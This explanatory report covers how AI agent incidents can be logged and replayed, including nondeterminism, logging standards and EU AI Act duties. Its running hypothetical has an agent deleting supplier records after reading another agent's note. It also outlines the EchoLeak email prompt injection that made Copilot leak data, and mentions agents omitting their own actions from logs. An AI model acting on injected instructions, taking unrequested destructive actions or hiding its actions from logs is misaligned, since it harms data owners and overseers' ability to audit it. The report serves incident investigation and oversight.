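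In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi considers the objection that the promise to preserve weights ends with the company, and suggests a commitment to have others take over the weights if that happens. The objection is serious for incident investigations because a court might especially want to examine a bankrupt provider's models. OpenAI's deprecation policy contains no commitment to keep weights. Under the policy, some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, which would help an investigator who has the money and asks in time.

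Providers retire features too. OpenAI's customers could store prompts on its servers as reusable objects until 30 November 2026, and the company has told them to move the text into their own code. A deployer who logged only a prompt's identifier and did not save the text elsewhere may have lost part of the context of every run that used that prompt.

To replay an incident after the model is retired, investigators need the weights to be preserved and a right to have someone run them. For a closed model, only the provider can preserve the weights or grant that right. METR's request that outside investigators run the models behind the Hugging Face attack themselves also depends on the provider's permission. With an open-weight model, the deployer can keep a copy of the weights, ideally along with the software that served the model.

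### Fewer interfaces accept a seed

Even when seeds were a standard feature, providers did not guarantee identical outputs. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says customers can get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs by reusing the same seed and keeping every other parameter the same. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, an older guide for the company's cloud customers, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint match. Requests that allow longer outputs generally give less repeatable ones, which is a problem for agents.

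Newer models often give the customer no control over sampling. OpenAI instructs developers to remove temperature and top-p from requests to its GPT-6 models unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support that setting. An agent on either model also has to use the newer Responses interface, because OpenAI does not support tool calls for them in the older Chat interface. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Ruby library does not include a seed among the parameters of a Responses call. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can still call tools through the Chat interface, but only with reasoning switched off. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reports that the seed is being phased out there too, although the Chat reference describes it as a beta feature.

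The version of Anthropic's interface dated 21 October 2026 returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k, a related setting that limits the draw to a fixed number of likely tokens. Earlier versions already rejected non-default values of these settings for Claude 4.7 and later models. Google still offers a seed. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the model makes a "best effort" to repeat its answer, without a guarantee. Google uses a random seed if the deployer doesn't set one, so a deployer that wants to log the seed should choose it and send it with every request.

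A log may also record a setting that never took effect. OpenRouter, an intermediary that forwards requests to models from many companies, silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7. A harness that sends "temperature 0" through OpenRouter gets a normal answer and logs a temperature that was never applied. Anthropic's error message is more useful to an investigator because the developer at least learns that the setting does nothing.

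When the customer cannot choose the sampling parameters, the provider still uses some values internally. Only the provider can record those values, the sampling method, the state of the random number generator and the draws behind the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI gives customers encrypted reasoning that they can send back in later calls. An investigator can therefore resubmit the recorded block, as long as OpenAI still accepts it, but cannot read or edit it. If B decided to delete the records somewhere in that block, the investigator cannot find the sentence in which it did so.

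OpenAI also doesn't let developers request token probabilities from the same reasoning models. Ravfogel and colleagues' method for reconstructing possible random draws after the fact requires those probabilities. Customers therefore can't fix these models' random draws in advance or infer them later.

The customer can still set the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. With GPT-6, the harness can change it mid-conversation through a special item in the input. The deployer should therefore record the effective settings for every call, since a single line of settings at the top of a log is no longer enough.

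### The same sum in a different order

A seed fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities to which the sampler applies them. Those come from billions of multiplications and additions, and computers do not always add in the same order. This makes a difference because they round after each step. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

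1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

In the first line, 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times. In the second, the machine adds the two small numbers first, and their sum is too large to be rounded away. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

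The software that runs language models almost never adds results in the order that a graphics chip's processing units finish. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that answers vary because this order is unpredictable. When it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip, the results agreed to the last bit.

The order changes because the server handles several customers' requests together, in a batch. Suppose a chip has four processing units. With four requests in the batch, each unit can add up the numbers for one request from beginning to end. With a single request, three units would be idle, so the software may split the sum into four parts, give one to each unit and add the four subtotals. The exact sum is the same, but grouping the numbers differently changes the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab calculated the same row of a matrix product alone and as part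 of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results differed by as much as 1,669, in sums with terms of up to a million. Each calculation gave the same result every time it ran.

The server is thus deterministic in the sense that it would return the same answers if it received exactly the same requests from everybody. This doesn't help the customer, because the customer sees only its own request, and the number of others in the batch depends on how busy the server is.

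Each call in an agent's run repeats most of the previous context, so servers save time by keeping intermediate results for text they have already processed. Some software adds up the saved results and the new ones separately, which again changes how the numbers are grouped. In the original run, the server may have processed only the last few hundred tokens of B's context and reused saved results for the rest. An investigator who sends the same context months later makes the server process all of it, so the rounding may differ even if no other customer is using the machine.

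Rounding errors this small can change which token the model picks when the top candidates are almost equally likely. To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. Temperature 0 involves no random sampling, so fixing the seed would have made no difference. The lab still got 80 different answers, and the most frequent appeared only 78 times. Two answers picked at random therefore had less than an 8 per cent chance of being identical.

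All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Later near-ties of the same kind produced the remaining variety. The figure of 80 comes from one model and one prompt, so it doesn't generalize, but the mechanism applies to any long output. Either continuation is harmless in Feynman's biography, but in B's run, how a near-tie between *delete* and *ask* resolved would decide what happens to the register.

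Batch-invariant software solves this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations that involve long sums to work this way. The hardest was attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. Attention software usually divides those tokens into as many parts as will keep the chip busy, for instance 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250. The lab fixed the size of the parts, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the new software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

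The batch-invariant software is slower. On a smaller model with one graphics chip, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention step. The improved version still took about 60 per cent longer than the standard software, although the lab had not put much effort into optimisation.

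Operators of open-weight models no longer have to build deterministic inference themselves. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used open-source inference engine (the software that runs a model and serves its answers). With this mode, every test of 50 trials produced only one distinct output. The mode builds on work by Thinking Machines Lab, which also published a demonstration for vLLM, another inference engine. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google offer no comparable guarantee for the seed settings they document. A company that runs its own model can also process one request at a time, as Shah did, which avoids the batch problem but wastes most of the chip's capacity.

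A batch-invariant engine can still give different results on another type of chip or with another software version, so preserved weights may not reproduce an old answer exactly on new machines. The operator also has to switch on batch-invariant mode before the incident. If B originally ran on an ordinary server, a deterministic server will give the same answer on every replay, but that answer may differ from the one B gave.

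For runs on ordinary servers, a provider could in principle log the size of every batch and how the server divided up each request, then recreate those conditions with dummy requests. Nobody seems to have tried this for incident investigations, and running the agent on a deterministic server from the start looks simpler. Whoever operates the server decides whether to do either, so a deployer that rents a closed model can ask for them but cannot create the record itself.

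### Tools and surroundings change

Even with a perfectly repeatable model, B's run would differ if its tools returned different results. The passage of time alone can cause this. Under A's note, suppliers were inactive if they had no order in the past twelve months. If the investigator reruns B three months later using the current date, suppliers who last ordered ten months before the incident will look inactive, and B may delete more records than it did originally. Someone who did not notice the date would blame the model or the note.

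Recording what the tools returned solves the problem as long as the agent repeats its original requests. According to Chawla and Koul, a recorded result is a faithful substitute if it depends only on the recorded input. A clock or a database does not meet this condition, because its answer also depends on hidden state. The developer also has to mark every place where the run interacts with the outside world. Chronicle makes any unmarked call live during replay, and its checks do not catch the omission.

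Nakajima forbids code in ActiveGraph to read the clock. The code instead takes the time from the recorded event, and it gets identifiers from a generator that always produces the same series. Such a rule belongs in the harness, so only its developer can produce this part of the record. For B, the harness would save the date it supplied and return the same date in every rerun.

When information arrives can matter too. GPT-6 can continue reasoning or call other tools while the harness is still waiting for an earlier tool result, and a user can send a correction while the model is working. A chronological list of inputs may not show what the model had already produced when each one reached it. If the employee writes "leave the old suppliers alone" while B is working, fault depends heavily on whether the message reached B before or after B issued the deletion. The harness therefore has to log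 where in the run each result and message entered. Chronicle does not yet capture tool calls that run in parallel, so current recording software may lag behind current agents here.

When an altered run makes a request that has no recorded response in the log, the replay software can stop, which ends the experiment. It can pass the request to the real register, which now holds different data and where a new deletion would do real damage. Or it can pass the request to a simulated tool, a separate copy of the register that accepts the same requests, returns data from the time of the incident and stores the changes that B makes. Only the simulated tool allows the counterfactual rerun to continue. Chawla and Koul likewise advise using a sandbox, an isolated environment where the tool can do no harm, when a replay executes a destructive tool live.

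ActiveGraph shows how much a log can reproduce without such a copy. Its software can fork a run by copying the events up to a chosen point and continuing from there with a change. For a run of 200 steps with a change at step 150, it takes the first 149 steps from the log without calling the model, then runs live from step 150. The fork restores the agent's own working data but not a supplier register that another company operates, so B's next lookup would go to the register as it is today.

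To build the simulated tool, the investigator needs an environment snapshot, a saved copy of the outside systems at a particular moment. A database operator can keep periodic copies and a log of every change between them, then reconstruct the state at 14:07, which is less wasteful than saving a full copy after every step. The shared workspace also needs periodic copies and a change log, and the investigator has to restore it to the same moment as the register. If the register is from 14:07 and the workspace is from the following morning, B may find notes that no agent had written yet, or miss one that A later deleted.

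Each snapshot has to come from whoever runs the system. The manufacturer can save its own workspace, but only the company that runs the register's database can save its internal state. Nobody in the investigation can save the state of public websites. The harness can store the pages that B received, but a rerun that visits other pages has to use a web archive or an invented substitute.

A simulated tool can also be more reliable than the original. If the original database returned an incomplete order history because it was overloaded, a copy that always answers in full removes a possible cause of the deletions. Before changing anything, the investigator should send B's recorded requests to the copy and compare the results with the recorded ones, as Canale and Soulis did in their simulated shop. The investigator then has to deliberately add faults like the incomplete history to the copy.

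### What works without exact repetition

The context, settings, seed and model name are therefore not enough to exactly repeat a run for most agents that run on a provider's servers. The harm is limited, because only some questions require exact repetition. The table shows what an investigator can still do when only one part of the record is missing.

| What is missing | Playback | Re-execution | Counterfactual rerun |
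|---|---|---|---|
| The seed, or arithmetic that repeats | Works | Shows how often an output occurs, not whether it recurs exactly | Works by comparing rates, but cannot hold the original draws fixed |
| The original model | Works | Impossible | Tests only a substitute model |
| The state of outside systems | Works | Works on the recorded contexts | Works for one model call at a time |
| The full contexts | Shows only outputs and tool results | Impossible, unless someone can rebuild the contexts | Same limitation |

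Playback never calls the model, and counterfactual reruns compare two groups of runs anyway, so neither depends on a model that repeats itself.

If the register cannot be recovered, the investigator can still take the recorded context from just after B opened A's note and sample only B's next output, with the original note and with a replacement. This needs no snapshot because no tool has to respond. If B plans to remove inactive suppliers in most samples with the original note and in few with the replacement, the note very probably shaped the plan. The experiment cannot show whether the plan would have led to deletions. Running it from a later step would also understate the note's influence, because B's earlier messages would still reflect what it had read.

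Losing the original model is worse. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement for Opus 4.5, and a deployer could rerun an old incident on it. The result would help the deployer decide whether its current agent is safe, but would provide little evidence of why the old one acted as it did. An unnoticed change of model is the most dangerous case, because the reruns appear normal but measure the wrong system's behavior. Comparing the reruns with the recorded action reveals only large changes. If B's original deletion never recurs in 100 reruns, something is probably wrong, but if it recurs in 40, the investigator cannot tell whether the original model's rate was 40% or 60%.

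A seed is still worth recording wherever an interface accepts one. On a deterministic engine with the original weights and software, it allows an exact repetition of everything the model did. On an ordinary server, it removes most of the randomness. In the earlier example, *delete*, *keep* and *ask* have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so two independent draws agree with a probability of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. If both calls use the same random number but a rounding difference lowers *delete* to 0.599 and raises *keep* to 0.301, the choice changes only when the number falls between 0.599 and 0.6, which happens once in a thousand draws. Over 100 such tokens, the chance of identical text would be about 90 per cent with the seed and practically zero without it. These figures are invented, and real rounding differences vary from token to token.

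The seed, like other ways of fixing random draws, is most useful for checking a single call. It takes up only a few bytes, so there is little reason to leave it out. But a deployer that can add only one more safeguard would do better to secure the model or the state of the register. An investigator without the seed needs more reruns, but can't rerun anything without the model.

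## What researchers and technical formats propose to record

People who propose logging rules for AI agents have several reasons to want records: to replay incidents, catch misuse, settle who is responsible and compare incidents across companies. An investigator therefore has to check each proposal field by field to see whether it would provide what a replay needs.

In 2024, Chan and colleagues made an early proposal for activity logs, which they define as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent. The inputs can come from users or tools, and a log can also record changes to the agent itself, such as an update to the model's weights. They suggest separate logs for tool use, internal reasoning, self-critique and memory management. The deployer and the tool provider could both log a tool call. The deployer's log is better for seeing how the tool influenced the agent, and the tool provider's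 is better for seeing the effects of using the tool.

They leave the level of detail open. A log may hold only summaries, a sample of actions, or actions above some threshold of significance. A regulator could also require the deployer to record everything the agent does, especially in a high-risk setting. Only a complete log would help much with A and B. Opening a note in a shared workspace is a trivial action, so a log with a significance threshold would probably include B's deletions but omit the step that may explain them.

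Chan and colleagues foresaw that investigators may have to combine the logs of several agents, for instance to follow a malfunction from one agent to the next. Their discussion of logs does not mention sampling parameters or seeds. They would put details of the model and harness on an agent card, a description attached to the agent's identifier that can cover the underlying system, harness framework, available tools and permissions. They offer all this as options for further study and don't argue for introducing it immediately.

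### Working back from possible causes

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and ask what information would reveal each one. They borrow this approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators treat a pilot's mistake as the last in a chain of causes that includes the airline's procedures, supervision and working conditions.

System factors, one of the three groups of causes, include training and the system prompt and stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Investigators would need a history of changes to the model to find such a cause, because it could not be found in the log of one conversation.

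Contextual factors vary with the task. A customer-support agent may give generic advice because a request limit stopped it from looking up the customer's orders. Ezell and colleagues illustrate cognitive errors with an agent that adds a payment service to a website. The agent may overlook existing code, fail to recognise that a subscription means repeated billing, build its own form for card numbers when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling. The researchers do not assume that these errors involve anything like human thought.

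The paper also sorts the information that could reveal these causes into three kinds: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. A table matches each item to the causes it can help identify. System prompts, change logs and records from the parts of the harness help identify system factors. User prompts, outside information and all the information about tools help identify contextual factors. The model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and the log's metadata help identify all three groups of causes.

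Two other items help with all three: the system's configuration (such as seeds, version and temperature) and access to the model and system. The table marks both with an asterisk as "primarily useful for reconstruction". The asterisk makes sense, because the seed is almost useless to someone who only reads the log. A deployer that expects investigators to read its logs, and never thinks about reruns, therefore has little reason to keep these fields, which suggests how they get lost.

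### What goes in the report and what stays in the archive

Ezell and colleagues would put some of this information in every incident report. The report would include the exact version of the model and system, and runtime details such as temperature and seed where these are not sensitive. It would link to public documentation and include either a redacted activity log or the parts of the log that reveal nothing private. For each tool, the report would give the tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do, which data or services it gives access to, whether it needs a login and what it collects about the user.

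Developers and deployers would retain the rest and give it to investigators on request. This would include the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, such as filters and any second model that checks the first one's answers. Timestamps and identifiers would show where each item belongs. Developers would also keep documentation of training and design, and a change log for each new version.

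For each tool, the archive would also record what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, which instructions the agent had, how it gained access and which errors occurred. It would include details of the tool's state before, during and after the interaction, such as the contents of a shopping cart. This is close to an environment snapshot, but the wording allows much less detail. A note that the register held 4,200 suppliers before the run and 4,100 afterwards would arguably satisfy it, but nobody could restart B from that note.

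For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues want secure programmes that let investigators examine the harness code and the model itself, using the same model version and runtime environment as in the incident. They also suggest asking users to voluntarily share information that developers and deployers lack, such as which accounts and permissions they gave an agent and which software was on their computer.

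With this division, someone who has only the report knows how the model was set up but not what it received, so an investigator also needs the archive to rerun anything. The report may also omit some of the settings the paper calls for, because a deployer can't report values that only the provider knows.

### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues test their framework on EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that worked without the victim clicking on anything. Under system factors, public information shows that Copilot's harness neither filtered out the malicious instructions nor stopped confidential data from leaving. The reason is unknown because Microsoft has not published the harness's design. The contextual factor is the email, which sat in an inbox that Copilot could read, though outsiders know little about which wordings would work. The cognitive error is still unknown, because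 it isn't clear whether Copilot distinguished the instructions from a user's request.

Besides the activity log and the model's reasoning, Ezell and colleagues ask for documentation and change logs covering Copilot's defences against such emails and Microsoft's later patch. They expect these records would let investigators identify the causes more precisely, judge whether the patch is adequate and estimate the remaining risk.

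Documents alone would probably not be enough to determine whether the patch is adequate. The direct test is to give the recorded email to the old and patched versions of Copilot many times, then try other wordings. This requires access to both versions and a copy of the mailbox. The paper includes model access in its general list, but not in its shorter list for EchoLeak.

Reruns could also help show which of the two possible cognitive errors occurred. Investigators could clearly label the email as untrusted text and rerun the old version of Copilot. If Copilot then ignored the email's instructions, it had probably failed to distinguish them from a user's request in the original incident. If it still obeyed them, the problem would more likely be how it acts on instructions it can recognise as untrusted.

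### Memory, autonomy and the limits of what a deployer sees

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what reports of attacks on agents should contain. They describe an incident as a trajectory, the whole sequence of steps that leads to the harm, and list 17 elements to document. These include all messages between agent and user, all reasoning tokens, the tools the agent called with their arguments and responses, and every message between agents. They also ask for as much of the context as possible, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed, because a manipulated context may no longer exist after the incident.

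Their main addition to the list from Ezell and colleagues is memory. A version number is enough for data that does not change. If the data has no version number or the agent can write to it, they want the log to include the full content, everything the agent reads, and every change it makes. The workspace is writable, so under this rule the log would contain the text of A's note and show that B read it, even if A deleted the note that evening.

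Another addition is the agent's autonomy, both theoretical (what the design allows) and effective (what the agent exercised during the incident). The delete tool might be designed to ask an employee for approval, but someone had set the harness to approve everything. A rerun has to reproduce the effective autonomy. If an employee checked each deletion in the original run and the rerun approves them automatically, B will appear more dangerous than it was.

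Pustozerova and colleagues apply the same distinction, between what was available and what the run used, to tools and groups of agents. They also propose recording the chain of delegation, so that investigators can tell whether an agent acted with a particular user's permissions or its own.

The 17 elements do not include the model version, the sampling parameters or the seed. The paper names reproducing an incident as one possible purpose of a report, but leaves open what information that would require. With these elements alone, an investigator could play back B's run in detail but would not know which model to call to rerun it. The paper also distinguishes the evidence a company logs from the part it discloses. An attacker might target a company with a duty to report because the report would expose its secrets.

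*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes the principle that monitoring data should let someone else trace the sequence of states, inputs, outputs and interactions that led to an incident, and connect it with the organisation's records of its safeguards. The paper warns that deployers may not be able to monitor the context that users supply. An agent that runs on an employee's own laptop would be one such case. The paper adds that the memory systems of current agents may not support tracing, and acknowledges that collecting less personal data can make tracing harder.

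Sidhu and colleagues also cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of them. A deployer that starts full recording only when an alarm goes off would therefore miss many incidents. The manufacturer, for example, noticed its missing suppliers days later, when it was too late to start recording.

### Settings by default, content on request

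Developers who follow any of these proposals also need names and formats for the data. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for what software records about its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation such as a model call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for model calls, document searches and tool calls.

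For a model call, the software must record the type of operation, the provider, the requested model if available, and the seed if the request includes one. Recommended fields include temperature, top-p, top-k, the maximum output length, and the name of the model that answered, which helps when the request used an alias. The number of input tokens the provider served from its cache is also recommended. An investigator could use this count to check whether the server had reused saved results in B's original run.

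OpenTelemetry makes recording content opt-in, including the system instructions, the messages sent to the model, its output, the tool descriptions, and the arguments and results of tool calls. It advises against capturing instructions, messages and outputs by default because they are sensitive and often large. With the default settings, the spans for B's deletion would include the names of the model and the tool, and might include the temperature and the number of tokens. They would not contain A's note, the supplier's number or the database's response. Pustozerova and colleagues' list, by contrast, includes the content of the run but not the model or its settings.

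A deployer that turns on content recording can still capture an incomplete context. The software may allow messages to be filtered or shortened, and the format's minimum for retrieved documents is an identifier and a relevance score, not the text. The input messages field, however, covers a single call and contains the history as the harness sent it. If the harness had compacted B's history before the deletion, a complete entry would show the compacted version, which is what the model received.

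These conventions are still in development, and OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository.

### Hashes in place of content

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an agent logging format that leaves out the content altogether. It was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF's page for the March version lists it as an individual draft without a working stream, and the draft's notice allows people to cite it only as "work in progress". Formal standards such as ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft prEN 18229-1 come from other bodies.

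The August version has twelve mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and software version, the type of action, its outcome, and whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. The model identifier is optional, and the seed and sampling parameters have no named fields. Raw inputs and outputs must not appear in the record. Optional fields hold their hashes instead, but a record of a tool call must contain a hash of the parameters, and a record of the result must contain a hash of the response.

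Each record also contains a hash of the one before it:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1))))

JCS writes the previous record in a fixed form, so the same data always gives the same bytes. SHA-256 computes a 256-bit hash of those bytes, and hex encoding writes the hash as 64 characters. If someone changes record 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 41. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so Sharif also provides for digital signatures and recommends storing a final hash of each session in a separate system.

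In systems that count as high-risk under EU law, the software must write a record before the agent changes outside data. B's deletion would then leave two records, one of the permission and one of the result. Sharif recommends that, where agents have a verified identity, a separate component, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, write the records, because an agent that logs its own actions could leave some out. Records written this way are stronger evidence of who did what, and in which order, than an ordinary log.

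Logging only hashes is much weaker for replay, because there is no practical way to calculate a text from its hash. B's context might have 75,000 characters and A's note 90, but the hash of each has 64. If a copy of A's note turns up in a backup, the investigator can hash it in the same form and compare the result with the logged hash of the tool response. A match shows that B received exactly this text. Without a copy, nobody can put the note back into B's context, and the model can't respond to the hash as it would to the note.

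An investigator can sometimes rebuild the context from other sources. If the old system prompts, tool descriptions and notes survive, there may be only a few dozen plausible combinations, and the investigator can hash each one to find the match. This fails when a missing piece has too many possible values. A database answer with 40 order dates, each on any of 365 days, has about 10^102 possible versions. But if the delete tool's only parameter is a supplier number from 1 to 10,000, the investigator can hash all 10,000 and find the one B deleted. Anyone else with the log can do the same, so hashing protects short content poorly.

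ActiveGraph can use hashes for playback only because it stores the model's responses alongside them. Sharif's draft permits similar storage. A company that wants raw data for debugging must put it in a separate system with access controls and link it through the record's identifier. But the draft does not require companies to keep raw data, so a company can follow the format completely and have nothing to replay.

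Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) made the opposite choice in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, another IETF draft, which was due to expire on 29 August 2026. Their format records the messages themselves, the inputs and results of tool calls and, where available, the model's reasoning. A digital signature protects the whole record against tampering without requiring the content to be removed. The format also covers the versions of the model and the agent's command-line program. Sampling parameters and the seed are not among the data elements that the draft matches to compliance rules, but developers can add fields.

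A transcript of this kind can differ from the context. If the harness shortened B's history, the investigator also needs the shortened text and the point at which it replaced the original. For coding agents, Birkholz and colleagues include a field that the other formats lack. It records the version-control commit, which identifies a saved state of the code. An investigator with access to the repository can use that one line in the log to restore the files, but not to restore a supplier register.

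No single format has prevailed. Another IETF draft criticises existing audit mechanisms for often recording isolated events without consistently showing who delegated a task, what the user intended or how permissions changed.

### The proposals side by side

In the table, "retained" marks data that Ezell and colleagues think developers and deployers should keep for investigators. A deployer can record only the hidden reasoning that the provider releases, even if a proposal asks for more.

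| | Chan and colleagues | Ezell and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues | OpenTelemetry | Sharif | Birkholz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | At the highest level of detail | Retained | Yes | Opt-in | Optional hash | As a transcript |
| Hidden reasoning | Suggested | Retained | Yes | No separate field | Optional hash | Where available |
| Outputs | All or selected | Retained | Yes | Opt-in | Optional hash | Yes |
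| Sampling parameters | Not named | In the report | Not listed | Recommended | No named field | As an extra field |
| Seed | Not named | In the report | Not listed | If the request has one | No named field | As an extra field |
| Model identifier | On the agent card | In the report | Not listed | Requested and actual name | Optional | Yes |
| Tool results | Suggested | Retained | Yes | Opt-in | Required hash | Yes |
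| Memory | Suggested | No separate item | Reads and changes | Retrieved documents, opt-in | No field | No separate entry type |
| Harness version | Framework, on the agent card | In the report | Protocol versions | No field for these calls | Required | Yes |
| Timestamps | Running time | Retained | Not listed | For each call | Required | Yes |
| **Playback** | At the highest level of detail | Yes | Yes | With content switched on | No | Yes |
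| **Re-execution** | No | Yes, with model access | Only if another record names the model and settings | With content switched on | No | If the contexts and settings are complete |
| **Counterfactual rerun** | No | Yes, if the tool state is a full copy | No | One model call at a time | No | One call at a time, or longer for some coding tasks |

The two formats can be used together. A gateway could write one of Sharif's records before each of B's deletions, while a separate, restricted store kept the full content in OpenTelemetry's fields under the same identifier. If both systems wrote the context in the same form before hashing it, the hash would show whether anyone had altered the stored copy. As long as the model remained available, the investigator could play back the run and sample B's next output with and without A's note. To let B continue from there, the manufacturer would also need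 a copy of the register from that moment, and neither format has a field for one.

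## What the law and formal standards require

All of these proposals and formats are voluntary. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding and requires logs for some AI systems. A firm could obey it and still be unable to replay a run, because the Act requires a record of events but doesn't expressly require the text that the model received. The logging rules also don't cover most agents, and they won't apply before December 2027.

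### Events and contexts

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk AI system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to record events relevant to identifying situations in which it may become a risk, or may change so much that someone has to check its compliance again. It must also be able to record events relevant to helping the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose.

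The Act does not define "event". It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input data led to a match and who verified the result. Even with these logs, an investigator would not be able to re-execute every search. If the system fails to recognise a wanted person, the log need not include the input image, because there was no match.

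For all other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. If the rule were applied to B, the log might show that B started at 13:52, opened a file in the shared workspace a minute later, looked up order dates 31 times and deleted 38 suppliers from 14:07 onward. That would serve the three purposes fairly well, since anyone monitoring B would notice 38 deletions. But an investigator could not put A's note back into B's context, because the log would not contain it. A log in Sharif's format, with hashes in place of content, might also satisfy the rule.

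Event logging differs from context recording mainly in that someone must decide in advance which events to log. A record of the full context also preserves causes that nobody anticipated, such as a careless note from another agent.

A regulator could read Article 12 more strictly, as requiring an agent's logs to include the tool results it acted on, because whether a deletion indicates a risk depends on why the agent made it. The phrase about a suitable degree of traceability allows this reading, but it equally allows a provider to disagree.

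### Who keeps the logs

The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) uses the Act's definition of a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The manufacturer is already the deployer of its purchasing agents, and it is also their provider if it built them itself, even though the model inside them belongs to another company. That company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the Act gives it separate duties.

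Under Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, system providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

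Both articles cover only logs that are under the company's control. A deployer that rents a model does not control what happens on the model provider's servers, so it has no duty to keep the hidden reasoning or the state of the random number generator. Article 25(4) of the Act partly addresses this by requiring the system provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system provider needs to comply. A 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule. But suppliers only have to provide what compliance requires, which may be no more than a list of events.

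Article 18 requires system providers to keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator who arrives in the second year can therefore expect to find a description of the agent's design, but there may be no record of its actions.

### Which agents are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it is used in one of the sensitive areas listed in Annex III. According to the law firm Cooley, these include employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment.

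Neither route depends on how autonomous the system is or how much damage it can do with its tools. An agent that sorts job applications is high-risk even if it can only write a ranking. Purchasing from businesses is not on the list, so an agent that can delete every entry in a supplier register is not high-risk. The 2026 amendment includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the technologies that bodies assessing high-risk systems may assess, but the code creates no logging duty.

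Some systems in the listed areas are exempt because they pose little risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Cooley reports that the Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register exempt systems in an EU database, but that Parliament and the member states kept the requirement in a simpler form.

The amendment also narrowed the product route. AI used only for convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For machinery, most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements, including those on logs and incidents, to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. An agent that controls a press in the manufacturer's factory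 could therefore be subject to a logging duty, while the agents in the purchasing department are not.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The logging rules may therefore not cover an agent that causes harm during a developer's internal test.

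### New dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them with Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline. The text in the Official Journal sets two new dates for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26:

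- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products

Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If replacing an agent's model counts as a significant change, few agents will stay exempt for long, because providers retire models quickly and an agent sold in 2027 may need a new model by 2028.

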